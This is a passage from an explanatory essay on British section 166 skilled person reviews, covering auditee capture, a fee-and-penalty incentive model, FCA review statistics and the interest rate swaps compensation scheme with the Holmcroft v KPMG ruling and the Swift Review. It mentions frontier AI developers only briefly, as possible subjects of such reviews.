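# Skilled person reviews: audits that a regulator orders and the audited firm pays for

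## What a skilled person review is and how firms capture their auditors

In a skilled person review, an outside expert examines a company on a regulator's orders, and the company pays. The regulator sets the questions and either picks the expert or approves the company's pick. The expert, whom British law calls a skilled person, is usually a consultancy, an accountancy firm or a law firm. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, orders these reviews under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has held a similar power over online services since January 2024, under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*.

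A skilled person review gives a regulator expertise that it lacks, at the firm's expense. This makes it a natural candidate for checking frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But the firm under review pays the reviewer, and whether this compromises the findings depends on what else the firm controls. The problem is easiest to see in an ordinary company audit, where the firm controls nearly everything.

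### The ordinary audit

Shareholders, lenders and pension savers rely on an outside auditor's check of a company's annual accounts, but the company's own board deals with the auditor. In large British public companies, the board's audit committee typically plays the key part in choosing and removing the auditor and agreeing the fee. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, concluded in its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) that these committees only partly solve the problem of companies selecting their own auditors.

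In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo explained why this tempts an auditor to be lenient. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper to do. Rival bidders know this, so they offer a first-year fee below cost and plan to recover the loss afterwards. If the client leaves before then, the auditor can't recover the money, which gives the client a hold over it. DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients discourage leniency, because an auditor who cheats for one client risks losing the profits from all the others. A big audit firm therefore has more to lose than a small one. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. Their objection weakens the argument only to a limited extent, because any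 profitable work that the client can give or withhold creates the same hold.

The prospect of selling services other than auditing can also compromise an auditor. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after overstating its earnings by $985 million over three years, which its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed. Investors who sued argued that the partner in charge was eager for business: his firm had passed him over for extra profit share in 1988 because he sold too few of its services, and the next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. A jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable.

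Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who recount the case in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), thought that auditors very rarely collude with a client to issue faulty accounts. In their view, bias usually enters while the auditor is weighing the evidence, before writing any opinion, and the auditor seldom notices it. A harsh opinion immediately hurts the auditor and people the auditor knows, while any harm from a lenient one comes later and falls on strangers. Accounting standards are often loose enough to support either opinion.

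Auditee capture occurs when a reviewer shades findings in favour of the firm under review because the firm controls something the reviewer wants or needs. It can happen without anyone lying, for example when the reviewer softens "serious failing" to "weakness" or decides not to open a file.

### Six levers, and who holds them

A firm may control the choice of reviewer, the scope of the work (the written list of questions, period and business areas to cover), payment, the prospect of later work, the reviewer's access to information, and comments on drafts. A skilled person review gives the regulator control of some of these and leaves others with the firm.

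The regulator takes over only part of the selection. Under section 166, it can appoint the reviewer itself (a regulator-appointed review) or order the firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved (a firm-appointed review). In a firm-appointed review, the firm puts forward its preferred candidate and the FCA decides whether to approve, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. This gives the FCA a veto more than a choice. Firm-appointed reviews are the usual kind, making up 26 of the 31 reviews counted in the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The FCA does check candidates for conflicts of interest and for "enough detachment", a test it describes in *Reports by skilled persons*, a chapter of its rulebook. Under the same chapter, it can approve the firm's existing auditor where that would save money.

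Of the means a firm has of influencing its auditor, control over scope passes most fully to the regulator. The FCA sets the review's purpose, the matters the report must contain and the timetable in a written notice. Before finalising the notice, the FCA normally discusses the scope, the candidate and the likely cost with the firm, so the firm can argue for narrower questions but cannot impose them.

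The firm pays for the review, either directly or through the regulator. In a firm-appointed review, the firm signs the contract and pays the reviewer. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, it signs the contract and recovers the cost from the firm as a fee. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the company pays the reviewer directly even if Ofcom made the appointment, but a court can order it to pay. A firm has more power to capture a reviewer if it can withhold payment, and a court order makes that hard.

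Current rules do little to reduce a reviewer's prospect of later work. The FCA's conflict tests cover relationships that exist when it considers a candidate, and its chapter on skilled persons has no rule against the firm hiring the reviewer after the report is in. The consultancies that do this work want financial firms as customers. On its sales page, *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews*, the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars offers itself to financial companies as their "preferred supplier" for the regulator's approval. In *FCA Skilled Person Reviews (s166)*, the consultancy Baringa offers to act as the skilled person or to work alongside a firm under review. None of this is improper, and it is not evidence that either has ever softened a finding. But a ban on later work for the reviewed firm would not fully remove the incentive to be lenient, because other firms also choose reviewers and may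 hear which ones are harsh.

Information is harder to classify. The firm holds the records and employs the people who understand them. Section 166 obliges the firm, and anyone who has supplied it with relevant services, to give the reviewer all the help the reviewer reasonably requires, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce that duty. The duty deals with outright refusal, but it does much less about a firm that answers each question exactly and volunteers nothing, because a reviewer can't ask for a document they don't suspect exists.

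The draft stage is a firm's last chance to change the wording of a report. In a firm-appointed review, the reviewer normally reports to the FCA through the firm, and the firm can normally comment in writing before the report goes in. This lets the firm correct factual mistakes that an outsider might make, but the risk is that it also negotiates over wording. The firm's contract with the reviewer must therefore let the FCA obtain interim reports, working papers and any drafts the firm has seen, so that FCA staff can compare an early version with the final one. This helps only when the FCA asks for the documents, and it expects not to need source data and working papers in most cases. A reviewer appointed by the FCA reports to it directly.

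Direct government inspection, carried out by the regulator's own staff or investigators it appoints, is the natural point of comparison. Ofcom's inspectors, for example, can enter business premises without a warrant on seven days' notice, watch the service running and copy documents, though Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* reserves such visits for serious or complex cases. The table compares the four designs, using the British rules for the last three.

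| Lever | Ordinary audit | Firm-appointed review | Regulator-appointed review | Direct government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Company, through its board and shareholders | Firm proposes or regulator nominates; regulator must agree | Regulator | Regulator sends its own staff or investigators |
| Scope | Law and standards set a minimum; company agrees the terms | Regulator, usually after talking to the firm | Regulator, usually after talking to the firm | Regulator, within its legal powers |
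| Payment | Company pays the auditor | Firm pays the reviewer | Firm pays the reviewer, or repays the regulator | At the FCA, regulated firms in general, through its fees |
| Later work | Company can reappoint, replace or buy other services | Firm and its competitors can hire the reviewer | Firm and its competitors can hire the reviewer; so can the regulator | None from the firm while the inspector stays in public service |
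| Information | Company holds it | Firm holds it, under a duty to assist | Firm holds it, under a duty to assist | Firm holds it; regulator can demand it and, at Ofcom, enter and copy |
| Drafts | Company discusses findings with the auditor | Firm normally comments first; regulator can call for drafts | Reviewer reports straight to the regulator | Regulator decides what to show the firm |

### A fee-and-penalty model

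DeAngelo's argument reduces to one line. A reviewer gains by softening a finding when

*F* > *d* × *P*

where *F* is the future fees that candour would lose (strictly, the profit on them), *d* is the chance that someone detects the softening, and *P* is the penalty if they do. The penalty includes damages, lost appointments and a spoiled name. *F* has two parts: the profit on the later work, and how far candour lowers the chance of getting it.

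The numbers in this example are invented. A consultancy earns £2 million for a review and hopes to win later work worth £3 million in profit. A harsh report would cut its chance of winning that work by 40 percentage points, so *F* is £1.2 million. Softened findings come to light one time in twenty and then cost the consultancy £10 million, so *d* × *P* is £0.5 million. The consultancy therefore gains £0.7 million on average by softening its findings. The cases below each change one thing in this example.

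| Arrangement (invented figures) | Future profit lost by candour | Chance of detection × penalty | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays, firm gives out later work | £1.2m | £0.5m | Softening |
| Taxpayer pays, firm gives out later work | £1.2m | £0.5m | Softening |
| Firm pays, regulator gives out later work; candour costs 5 points, not 40 | £0.15m | £0.5m | Candour |
| Firm pays, firm gives out later work; detection rises from 5% to 15% | £1.2m | £1.5m | Candour |

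Charging the taxpayer instead of the firm would not change the consultancy's incentives, because it collects its £2 million whether the report is harsh or mild. Its incentives would change if someone other than the firm controlled its next appointment. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the reviewer's work to test whether the report was accurate, would also change them, in this example once the chance of detection passes 12%. Who pays matters only if the firm can withhold payment. If the firm could refuse a candid reviewer the last quarter of the fee, £0.5 million, without consequence, *F* would rise to £1.7 million, and even a 15% chance of detection would no longer be enough.

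Some evidence from ordinary audits suggests that auditors' concern about penalties can outweigh their concern about fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how audit firms' local offices treat their largest clients, found that among companies in possible distress, bigger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. The researchers attributed this to auditors protecting their reputations. Looking at fees instead, Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) reasoned that if the law forced companies to change audit firms periodically, bargaining power would shift to the auditor, who would have less reason to fear dismissal.

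The model represents softening as a calculated choice, though much of it may not be. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors hard accounting cases. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that an outside investor had hired them. In another experiment, members of the public valued a company as agents for its buyer or its seller. They worked for a flat fee, for payment by results, or with a chance of future business. In private estimates, where accuracy earned a bonus, sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. How they were paid made no significant difference.

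That result is some evidence against the view that future fees are the whole explanation. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, with at most $10 of future business at stake, so it could easily have missed an effect of money. A reasonable reading is that people favour whoever they think they are working for, and that fees may add to this bias. If so, a contract with the regulator is worth having even when the firm still pays. The most direct test of changing auditors' terms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.

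### When the regulator has too much influence, or too little

Any power over the reviewer that is taken from the firm has to go to someone else. If the regulator hands out the next appointment, a reviewer may be tempted to harden findings to please it, just as a reviewer may be tempted to soften them to please a firm. Regulators are also direct customers. BDO's *What is a Section 166 or Skilled Person Review?* lists a separate panel through which the accountancy firm sells services to them. The FCA can talk to the reviewer during the work, refocus a long review partway through, and discuss the final report without the firm present. Each of these powers helps the FCA catch capture by the firm, but also gives it a chance to pressure the reviewer. The firm's right to comment on drafts, described above as a problem, is one of its few protections against that pressure. Keeping that right, and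 recording what the firm asked for and what changed, seems better than abolishing it.

The opposite danger is that the regulator relies on the report and lets the reviewer make judgements that the law gives to the regulator. The FCA says it may order a review because it lacks the expertise or staff to do the work itself. A regulator in that position may also struggle to tell a good report from a poor one. Hamblin (2016), in *How to survive a section 166 review*, joked about an inexperienced FCA official who gets out of his depth on a visit and tells the bank to send for KPMG. In *Further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013), HSF Kramer, a law firm that acts for firms under review, called the official guidance "disappointingly thin" on how the regulators would monitor the quality and cost of reviewers' work.

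Parliament carefully separated the expert's advice from the regulator's decision in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Before Ofcom can order a company to deal with terrorist or child sexual abuse material under section 121, it must obtain a report from a skilled person it has appointed itself. The report's stated purpose is to help Ofcom decide whether to give the order and to advise on what the order might require. The decision remains Ofcom's, but this is useful only if Ofcom has people able to disagree with the expert.

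## The Financial Conduct Authority's section 166 reviews

### From reporting accountants to skilled persons

The FCA's power to order reviews grew out of the Bank of England's decision not to inspect banks' books itself. In October 1984 the Bank, which then supervised British banks, had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers. A committee under the Bank's governor saw no need for a new system of supervision and proposed enlisting the banks' auditors, who already examined the books. Collins, Dewing and Russell (2019), in *Auditors and regulatory work (1987-2013)*, follow this arrangement through to the creation of the FCA.

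Under section 39 of the *Banking Act 1987*, the Bank of England could require a bank to provide a report by an accountant or another professional. The bank appointed someone whom the Bank of England had nominated or approved, as firms still do in firm-appointed reviews today. These "reporting accountants" were usually the bank's own auditors. The Bank of England ordered 728 reports in 1991/92. In its first full year of using them, it found that the reports mostly confirmed its own view of a bank's systems and did not reveal major new weaknesses. Its supervisors may already have known the banks well, or auditors may have been slow to criticise systems they had worked alongside for years. The reports were never published, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

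The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* replaced this system in December 2001. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, could order a report on any kind of financial firm, and from lawyers, actuaries or computer specialists as well as accountants. As first passed, section 166 still let the firm make every appointment, subject to the regulator's approval. The FSA used the power sparingly. Collins and colleagues show that it ordered seven reports in 2001/02, against 251 in the last year of the old system. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the FSA told a House of Lords committee that it had been wrong to use so few outside reports and to rely so much on what firms told it. By 2012/13 it was ordering 113 a year.

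The Financial Services Act 2012 rewrote section 166 with effect from April 2013. The new section let the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, appoint reviewers themselves and charge the firm. It also required the firm to help the reviewer, a duty the original section had placed only on the firm's suppliers.

The 2012 Act added a narrower power, section 166A, for firms that have broken a rule about collecting information and keeping it up to date. The regulator can have a skilled person collect or update the information at the firm's expense. The reviewer gathers facts and need not give an opinion. Any person must give the help that the reviewer reasonably requires, and a confidentiality agreement does not prevent this if the regulator approved the request beforehand.

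### How a review runs

A review usually starts when FCA supervisors have a concern they can't resolve from what they already know, for example after a bad visit, doubtful financial returns or signs of money laundering. Besides ordering a review, they can send their own staff, demand documents or appoint investigators, according to *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons*, the chapter of the FCA's supervision manual that covers these reviews. The chapter favours investigators for establishing past facts or gathering evidence for a penalty, and a skilled person when the FCA wants expert analysis or recommendations. Supervisors also consider how cooperative the firm has been and whether they could trust it to examine itself.

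A review also costs the FCA little, because the firm under review pays the skilled person, whereas the FCA recovers the cost of investigators from all regulated firms through its general fees. Solicitors Journal's *Latest annual report shows significant uptick in the FCA’s interventions* suggested that reviews might become more attractive to the FCA as its financial reserves shrank.

SUP 5 gives four purposes for a review:

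- **Diagnostic:** to find out what is wrong and how serious it is, for example when a firm cannot state its own financial position.
- **Monitoring:** to follow a known risk, or to look closely at a part of the business that the FCA does not understand well enough.
- **Preventative:** to recommend repairs before a weakness causes harm, such as poor controls over clients' money.
- **Remedial:** to help design compensation or a repair plan, or to report on whether the firm is carrying it out.

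A diagnostic reviewer judges the firm and leaves, while a remedial reviewer may work beside its managers for a long time, as KPMG did in the compensation scheme for mis-sold interest rate swaps. This longer contact gives the remedial reviewer more opportunity to adopt the managers' point of view.

In discussions before the FCA sends its written requirement notice, the firm can argue that a different regulatory tool would be enough. The notice can specify the form of the report.

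Either the firm or the FCA then appoints the reviewer. The FCA may prefer to do so itself when it needs a report urgently, the subject is sensitive, or one report will cover several firms. It keeps a Skilled Person Panel, a list of suppliers sorted into 12 subject areas, or "lots", such as financial crime, governance and market abuse. When the FCA makes the appointment, the panel lets it buy services in line with public procurement law. It may then invite bids and compare the candidates' skills, staffing, conflicts of interest and commercial terms. A firm making its own appointment may propose any suitable supplier, on the panel or not, and the FCA can give it a shortlist.

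The conflict checks cover whether a candidate would be reviewing its own work. An accountancy firm that audited the accounts, or a consultancy that helped build the computer system, may be a poor judge of that work. The FCA also examines commercial ties more closely when the findings are likely to be contentious and could lead to disciplinary action. Under SUP 5, all of these are factors to weigh, and none automatically rules a candidate out.

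When the firm appoints the reviewer, the FCA sets some of the terms of their contract. The reviewer must cooperate with the FCA and deliver on time. The firm must waive any duty of confidentiality that would limit what the reviewer can tell the FCA. The reviewer must also tell the FCA if it believes that the firm has broken the rules in a way that matters to the FCA, or that the firm may be about to fail, even if the issue falls outside the questions in the notice. The FCA can enforce these terms in court even though it did not sign the contract, and the firm and the reviewer cannot change or cancel them without its consent.

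The reviewer also cannot defend itself against the FCA by raising an unrelated dispute with the firm, so an unpaid bill would probably not excuse withholding findings. But none of the compulsory terms protects the fee, so a firm that dislikes a report can still dispute the invoice, and the reviewer has to pursue the money on its own.

The firm must help the reviewer by giving access to its records during business hours, providing explanations, and letting the reviewer question its auditor. It does not have to hand over documents protected by legal privilege, which may include a lawyer's candid account of what went wrong. The firm also has a duty to the FCA to take reasonable steps to make sure that the reviewer delivers the report.

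During the work, the reviewer normally speaks to the FCA directly but is usually expected to keep the firm informed of their communications. The FCA can give the reviewer confidential information and say which subjects the reviewer must not discuss with the firm. The firm normally reads the finished report and comments on it before the FCA receives it, but SUP 5 provides for this only when the firm appointed the reviewer.

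The regulator decides what happens after a review. In one case that the FSA described without naming the firm, a review found weaknesses in how a life insurer's board worked, and the insurer agreed to appoint independent directors. In another, a skilled person helped to re-examine Lloyds TSB's past sales of an investment product, which revealed a significant number of unsuitable sales. The FSA fined the bank £1.9 million in 2003. *Use the (en)force(ment)* (Allinson, 2024) notes that a skilled person review often comes before this kind of re-examination of past sales. The FCA's *EG 3.3 Reports by skilled persons (section 166)*, part of an older guide to enforcement, states that the reports support enforcement as well as supervision. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) presents reviews as an escalation for serious or persistent problems that a firm has not fixed, with formal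 enforcement as a further step.

A firm reading a draft therefore knows that the report may become evidence against it, so it has good reason to dispute a word like "systemic".

### How many, and at what cost

In 2025/26 the FCA ordered 31 reviews, which 11 firms carried out. Twelve concerned financial crime, eight concerned controls and risk management, and only one concerned technology. All but three examined firms without a dedicated FCA supervision team, which the FCA reserves for firms with the greatest potential impact on consumers and markets. This suggests that outside reviewers do much of their work where the FCA has the fewest staff per firm, although the figure is unsurprising because these smaller firms are far more numerous.

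The number of reviews has fallen quickly since 2023/24. Foot Anstey's *Key takeaways from the FCA’s Annual Report and Accounts and Enforcement Data* gives 47 for 2022/23 and 83 for 2023/24. The FCA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-2025* lowers the second figure to 78 because the FCA had cancelled five reviews. The FCA ordered 47 in 2024/25. The total for 2025/26 was 60% lower than two years earlier, and the FCA ordered only eight reviews in the three months to June 2026.

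Costs are much harder to compare over time, because the regulators have counted them in different ways.

| Year | Reviews ordered | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001/02 (FSA) | 7 | £4m | Estimated total for the year's reports |
| 2007/08 (FSA) | 29 | £5.8m | Estimated total for the year's reports |
| 2012/13 (FSA) | 113 | £176.4m | Estimated total for the year's reports |
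| 2024/25 (FCA) | 47 | £44.7m | Work done during the year, including on unfinished reviews |
| 2025/26 (FCA) | 31 | £47.6m | Full cost of the 19 reviews completed in the year |

The last two rows don't show that spending rose while the number of reviews fell. The £47.6 million includes work from earlier years, some of which the FCA had already counted in earlier totals, and leaves out all spending on reviews still running in March 2026. The FSA's figures also cover firms whose reviews the PRA may now order and report separately.

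The 19 completed reviews cost an average of £2.5 million each, but that average is a poor guide to what a firm should expect to pay. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) shows that three of the 19 were in insurance and cost £624,784 together, or about £208,000 each. The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million, 14 times as much, and they probably include a few very large bills. In 2012/13, the last year for which Collins and colleagues give a range, the cheapest report cost £6,475 and the most expensive cost £40 million, more than a fifth of the year's total.

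### Does the regulator choose?

The firm under review usually appoints the reviewer, although in law the regulator always has the last word. Firms made the appointment in 26 of the 31 reviews in 2025/26, and the FCA in five. The year before, firms made 41 appointments and the FCA six. In the first quarter of 2026/27, the FCA made none of the eight appointments. When the firm makes the appointment, the FCA describes it as responsible for selecting the reviewer, subject to the regulator's approval.

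The few reviews for which the FCA appointed the reviewer itself are also concentrated in insurance. In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) disclosed that it had contracted directly for six of the nine insurance reviews ordered in 2024/25 and three of the seven in 2025/26. The totals for all industries imply that it appointed the reviewer in two of the 62 reviews outside insurance over those two years. In 2023/24, it made four of the eight appointments at general insurance and protection firms, according to Insurance Times. The FCA gives no reason. It may have been running exercises across several insurers at once, which is one of its stated grounds for appointing the reviewer itself, but this is a guess.

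The FCA's annual appointment figures can understate its influence, though. They don't distinguish firms that got their first choice from those that chose from an FCA shortlist, and they don't record how many candidates the FCA refused. A count of refusals would largely show how much influence the FCA has. Approval is a formality if the FCA almost never refuses anyone. But if it often refuses weak candidates, consultancies have good reason to keep its respect, and firms will learn not to propose reviewers known for leniency.

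A consultancy that wants this work usually has to persuade the firm first and then the FCA. In the fee-and-penalty model, the FCA's veto raises the penalty for writing a report so lenient that the regulator notices. It does much less to reduce the advantage of reviewers whom firms find reasonable to deal with. That advantage stops affecting the appointment only when the FCA appoints the reviewer itself, which it rarely does outside insurance.

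### What firms and critics complain of

Firms complain most about the cost. When the FSA consulted on its new power in 2001, financial firms and their trade bodies asked it to justify each review rigorously, control what reviewers charged, and give firms a say in who was appointed and what the review covered. Small firms were especially worried. The FSA agreed that it would decide case by case, normally consult firms, and publish the number and cost of reviews. It also said it would not use reviews for routine monitoring or as a substitute for employing permanent staff.

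The regulators have kept the promise to publish. The assurance about staff is harder to reconcile with SUP 5, under which the FCA now considers whether it has the people to do the work itself. SUP 5 also offers firms little control over cost. The FCA asks for estimates and final costs, mainly to inform its own choice of tools, and where a reviewer looks likely to exceed the estimate, the chapter says only that the reviewer "will no doubt wish to advise the firm". The FCA's main defence is that it already considers cost when deciding whether to order a review, including whether the firm will benefit from the work and whether it should have done the work anyway. The second question has some merit, because a firm that has neglected its money laundering checks for years has been saving money that it now spends on a reviewer.

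Firms also complain that a review can grow. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Overview*, a law firm's briefing for clients, calls reviews "challenging, costly and time consuming" and treats negotiation over the scope as the first stage of managing one. The concern is reasonable, because the FCA can refocus a long review partway through and the reviewer must report serious breaches even if nobody asked about them. The FCA responds to this concern by stating the scope and timetable in a written notice and by holding regular progress updates on larger reviews. I don't think a tighter limit would be an improvement. If a reviewer could look only at the questions in the notice, a firm that knew its worst problem could try to negotiate a scope that left it out.

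Critics from outside the industry worry more about who does the reviewing. Lord Myners, a former Treasury minister, told the House of Lords committee that in some years the four largest accountancy firms had received all of the fees. He wondered whether auditors had escaped scrutiny after the financial crisis partly because the regulator had delegated some of that scrutiny to them. By then the FSA had told another parliamentary committee that its supervisors increasingly preferred an independent assessment to one by the firm's own auditor. In 2013 it set up the first panels, with 14 to 25 firms for each subject.

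The panels expanded the pool of candidates more than the group of firms that get the work. Collins and colleagues note that the four largest accountancy firms sat on every panel, and that in 2013/14 just 11 firms carried out 33 reports. In 2024/25, 18 firms shared 47 reviews, and in 2025/26, 11 firms shared 31. In all three years, that is roughly three reviews per firm. These averages don't show whether one or two consultancies take most of the work or the money.

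The small size of the pool matters more because some of its members also advise firms under review. Forvis Mazars, for example, offers both to act as a skilled person and to support firms during a review by somebody else and "limit the impact". The experience is useful to both kinds of client, and a former reviewer can help a nervous firm answer questions properly. But a consultancy may review one insurer this year and hope to advise its competitor next year, and the FCA's conflict checks don't cover this dependence on the industry as a whole.

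## Compensation for mis-sold interest rate swaps and the ruling on KPMG

Nine banks made thousands of compensation decisions about small businesses, which skilled persons checked mostly between 2013 and 2016. An ordinary section 166 report helps the regulator decide what to do about the firm. In this scheme, the reviewer's approval also determined what a customer received, although the customer had no say in choosing the reviewer or writing its instructions.

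### The products and the scheme

The banks had sold these businesses interest rate hedging products, contracts meant to protect a borrower against rising rates. With a cap, the business pays a fee and the bank covers any interest above an agreed rate. With a swap, the business in effect exchanges a variable rate for a fixed one. The bank pays the business when market rates are above the fixed rate, and the business pays the bank when they are below it. A collar sets an upper and a lower limit on the rate the business pays. In a structured collar, that rate can go up if market rates fall below the lower limit.

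After the financial crisis, interest rates fell to record lows. For example, a business that had fixed its rate at 5.5% on £1 million would owe the bank £50,000 a year once the market rate reached 0.5%, on top of the interest on its loan. Leaving the contract early meant paying a "break cost", roughly the value of the payments the bank would lose, and banks had often failed to explain how large this could be.

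By the spring of 2012 newspapers and MPs were pressing the FSA to act. It had little proof of how widespread the mis-selling was, and its legal powers looked slow to use. Many of the customers also had weak legal claims, according to *APPG v FCA* (2025), a High Court judgment on a later challenge by a group of parliamentarians. Most were businesses with no right to sue over a breach of the FSA's sales rules, and the older claims had passed the legal time limit. The FSA therefore negotiated a voluntary scheme with Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and RBS in June 2012, and five more banks joined.

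The FSA's *Interest Rate Hedging Products Factsheet* set out how the banks would treat "non-sophisticated" customers. Those with structured collars would get compensation without having to show that the bank had broken any rule. The banks would review sales of swaps and simple collars, but would review sales of caps only if the customer complained.

Each bank appointed its own skilled persons and paid them. The regulator approved the appointments but did not yet have the power to make them itself. The reviewers worked to terms the FSA had agreed with the banks. A bank decided whether it had broken the rules and what it owed, and the skilled person then checked the decision. Barclays, for instance, undertook to make an offer only if KPMG considered it "appropriate, fair and reasonable", according to a notice published by Jameson Legal. The reviewer could block an offer but not replace it with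 a better one.

By 30 September 2016 the scheme had taken in 30,784 sales. The FCA's *Progress of sales through stages of the review* shows that 10,577 of them were excluded because the customer was classed as "sophisticated". Customers accepted 13,936 offers worth £2.2 billion including interest, an average of about £158,000. Running the scheme cost the banks roughly another £920 million.

### Holmcroft's case against KPMG

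Barclays offered its customer Holmcroft Properties basic compensation but rejected the company's claim for consequential loss, meaning further losses caused by the mis-sale. The FCA explains that the scheme added 8% simple interest to refunds to cover lost opportunities, and that customers who thought they had lost more could claim the difference. KPMG confirmed that Barclays' decision was fair, and Holmcroft sought judicial review of KPMG's approval.

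Judicial review allows a court to set aside a public body's decision if it was unlawful, unfair or irrational. Since a 1987 case about the City of London's takeover panel, English courts have also reviewed decisions by private bodies that perform a public function. What counts as a public function is unsettled. Williams, a legal academic who examined Holmcroft's case, observed that judges and scholars had made little attempt to draw a single test from the rulings.

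There was a good argument that KPMG's function was public. The regulator had insisted on an independent reviewer, approved KPMG and relied on its reports. Barclays could not make an offer without KPMG's consent. If the FSA's own staff had done the same checking, a customer could at least have asked a court to review how they did it.

The Divisional Court rejected the claim in February 2016, "not without some hesitation" (Brick Court Chambers, *Divisional Court finds “not without some hesitation”*, 2016). The judges held that KPMG played an important part in the scheme but that its role had no direct public element. According to Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented KPMG, the judges also found no error in its handling of Holmcroft's case that would have breached a public law duty, even if KPMG had owed one.

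The Court of Appeal reached the same result in 2018 for different reasons. According to the Law Gazette, it found that the lower court had focused too narrowly on the source of KPMG's power and should have considered the wider regulatory and factual background. On that wider view, the scheme existed to settle private claims between customers and their bank. CMS's *Court of Appeal upholds decision that a private company is not amenable* reports that the regulator did not intend to take part in those negotiations and that KPMG's work involved no question of policy. Mondaq's *When can a private body be amenable to judicial review* adds that the judges also noted that the regulator had set up no process for complaints about the skilled person and had not meant public law to cover its approvals.

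Customers had no way to complain about the reviewer, and the court treated this as one sign that they should not have judicial review either. The way a regulator designs a scheme can therefore affect whether the reviewer is subject to judicial review.

The ruling may not protect every skilled person. A bank appointed KPMG as part of a voluntary scheme. A reviewer appointed by the regulator itself to help it exercise a legal power would be closer to the regulator's own work. Because the Court of Appeal considered the context of KPMG's role, a court could rule differently on such a reviewer.

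### What remained for customers

A customer who thought a reviewer had wrongly approved a low offer had few other options. The reviewer's contract was with the bank. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held in a separate case, *CGL Group v RBS*, that the banks owed customers no duty of care in carrying out the review. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court, at the time took complaints only from businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below €2 million.

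Customers could still sue over the original sale if they did so before the legal deadline and could afford it. The banks won 12 of the 14 cases that reached judgment, but many others settled. Of 193 court claims issued by excluded customers, 63% ended in a payment, while the banks upheld only 11% of the complaints that excluded customers made directly. Stronger claims may have been more likely to go to court, but the gap also suggests that being able to pay for lawyers made a difference.

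Complaints about the regulator achieved little. In 2013 a judge refused permission for a challenge to the scheme's terms. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2023) accepted that the scheme had significant flaws but did not uphold a complaint that the FCA had failed to make the banks pay appropriate compensation.

This affects how far anyone can trust the reviewers. In the fee-and-penalty model, a reviewer has less reason to soften findings if someone is likely to notice. An underpaid customer has a stronger motive to look for mistakes than the bank or a busy regulator. But customers could not take a reviewer to court, and at first they could not read the scheme's rules, because the FSA had agreed to keep them confidential. The FCA got the banks to agree to publication only after pressure from the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

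### What the Swift Review found

In June 2019 the FCA appointed John Swift QC, a competition lawyer, to examine how it and the FSA had handled the scheme. In his report, published in December 2021, Swift supported the choice of a voluntary agreement, which had probably served the customers it covered better than the alternatives. His main criticism was that the agreement excluded some customers.

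The FSA first proposed to include every customer in the class its sales rules protected most. The banks objected, and the FSA gave way within about 24 hours. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Swift told MPs that he had found no record from the time explaining why. The revised scheme excluded any business that met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, assets above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. Swift called this arbitrary, since none of these shows whether the owner understands derivatives. In January 2013 the FSA applied the limits to whole groups of companies and also excluded customers whose products covered more than £10 million of borrowing.

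The Treasury, which then controlled two of the banks, had pressed the FSA to find ways to cut the cost, but Swift concluded that the FSA had made its own decision. He thought the FSA made the last concessions mainly because it had set itself a deadline of 31 January.

The FCA later estimated that between 11% and 33% of sales to the excluded customers involved mis-selling, with uncompensated losses of between £200 million and £3 billion.

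Swift was much less critical of the reviewers. He told MPs that he was "absolutely confident" of their skills and independence, and that he had seen no backsliding by the banks, which were under considerable pressure from them. This is useful evidence that reviewers can stand up to firms that choose and pay them. However, Swift's team did not re-examine individual cases, and his conclusion that each bank's customers had received fair outcomes relied on what the skilled persons had reported.

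Swift's team compared the results across banks, which nobody had done before, and found that some banks had cancelled contracts and refunded customers in full more often than others. Differences between the banks' customers could explain some of this, but Swift could not assure the FCA that outcomes had been consistent.

The scheme's headline figures do not show whether the reviewers were tough, because the agreed standard on explaining break costs was so demanding that they had little discretion. The FCA's *Interest rate hedging products*, a progress table to March 2016, reports that 91% of assessed sales broke the rules. At one bank, 97% of contracts failed.

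Judgement mattered more at the next stage, when the bank had to decide what the customer would have done if the bank had sold the product properly. If the customer would have bought nothing, the bank cancelled the contract and refunded the payments. It generally owed less if the customer would have bought a cap instead. Customers accepted 5,655 offers based on an alternative product, which was 41% of all the offers they accepted. A lenient reviewer could have approved too many of these offers without affecting the 91% figure.

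### Poor reviewing or poor instructions

The largest failure that Swift identified was outside the reviewers' control. All but 291 of the 10,577 exclusions resulted from numerical limits, so a reviewer with no commercial ties to any bank would have had to exclude the same businesses. The banks had more influence over these limits than a firm normally has over the scope of a section 166 review, because they could refuse to sign the agreement, whereas a firm can dispute a regulator's written notice but cannot refuse it.

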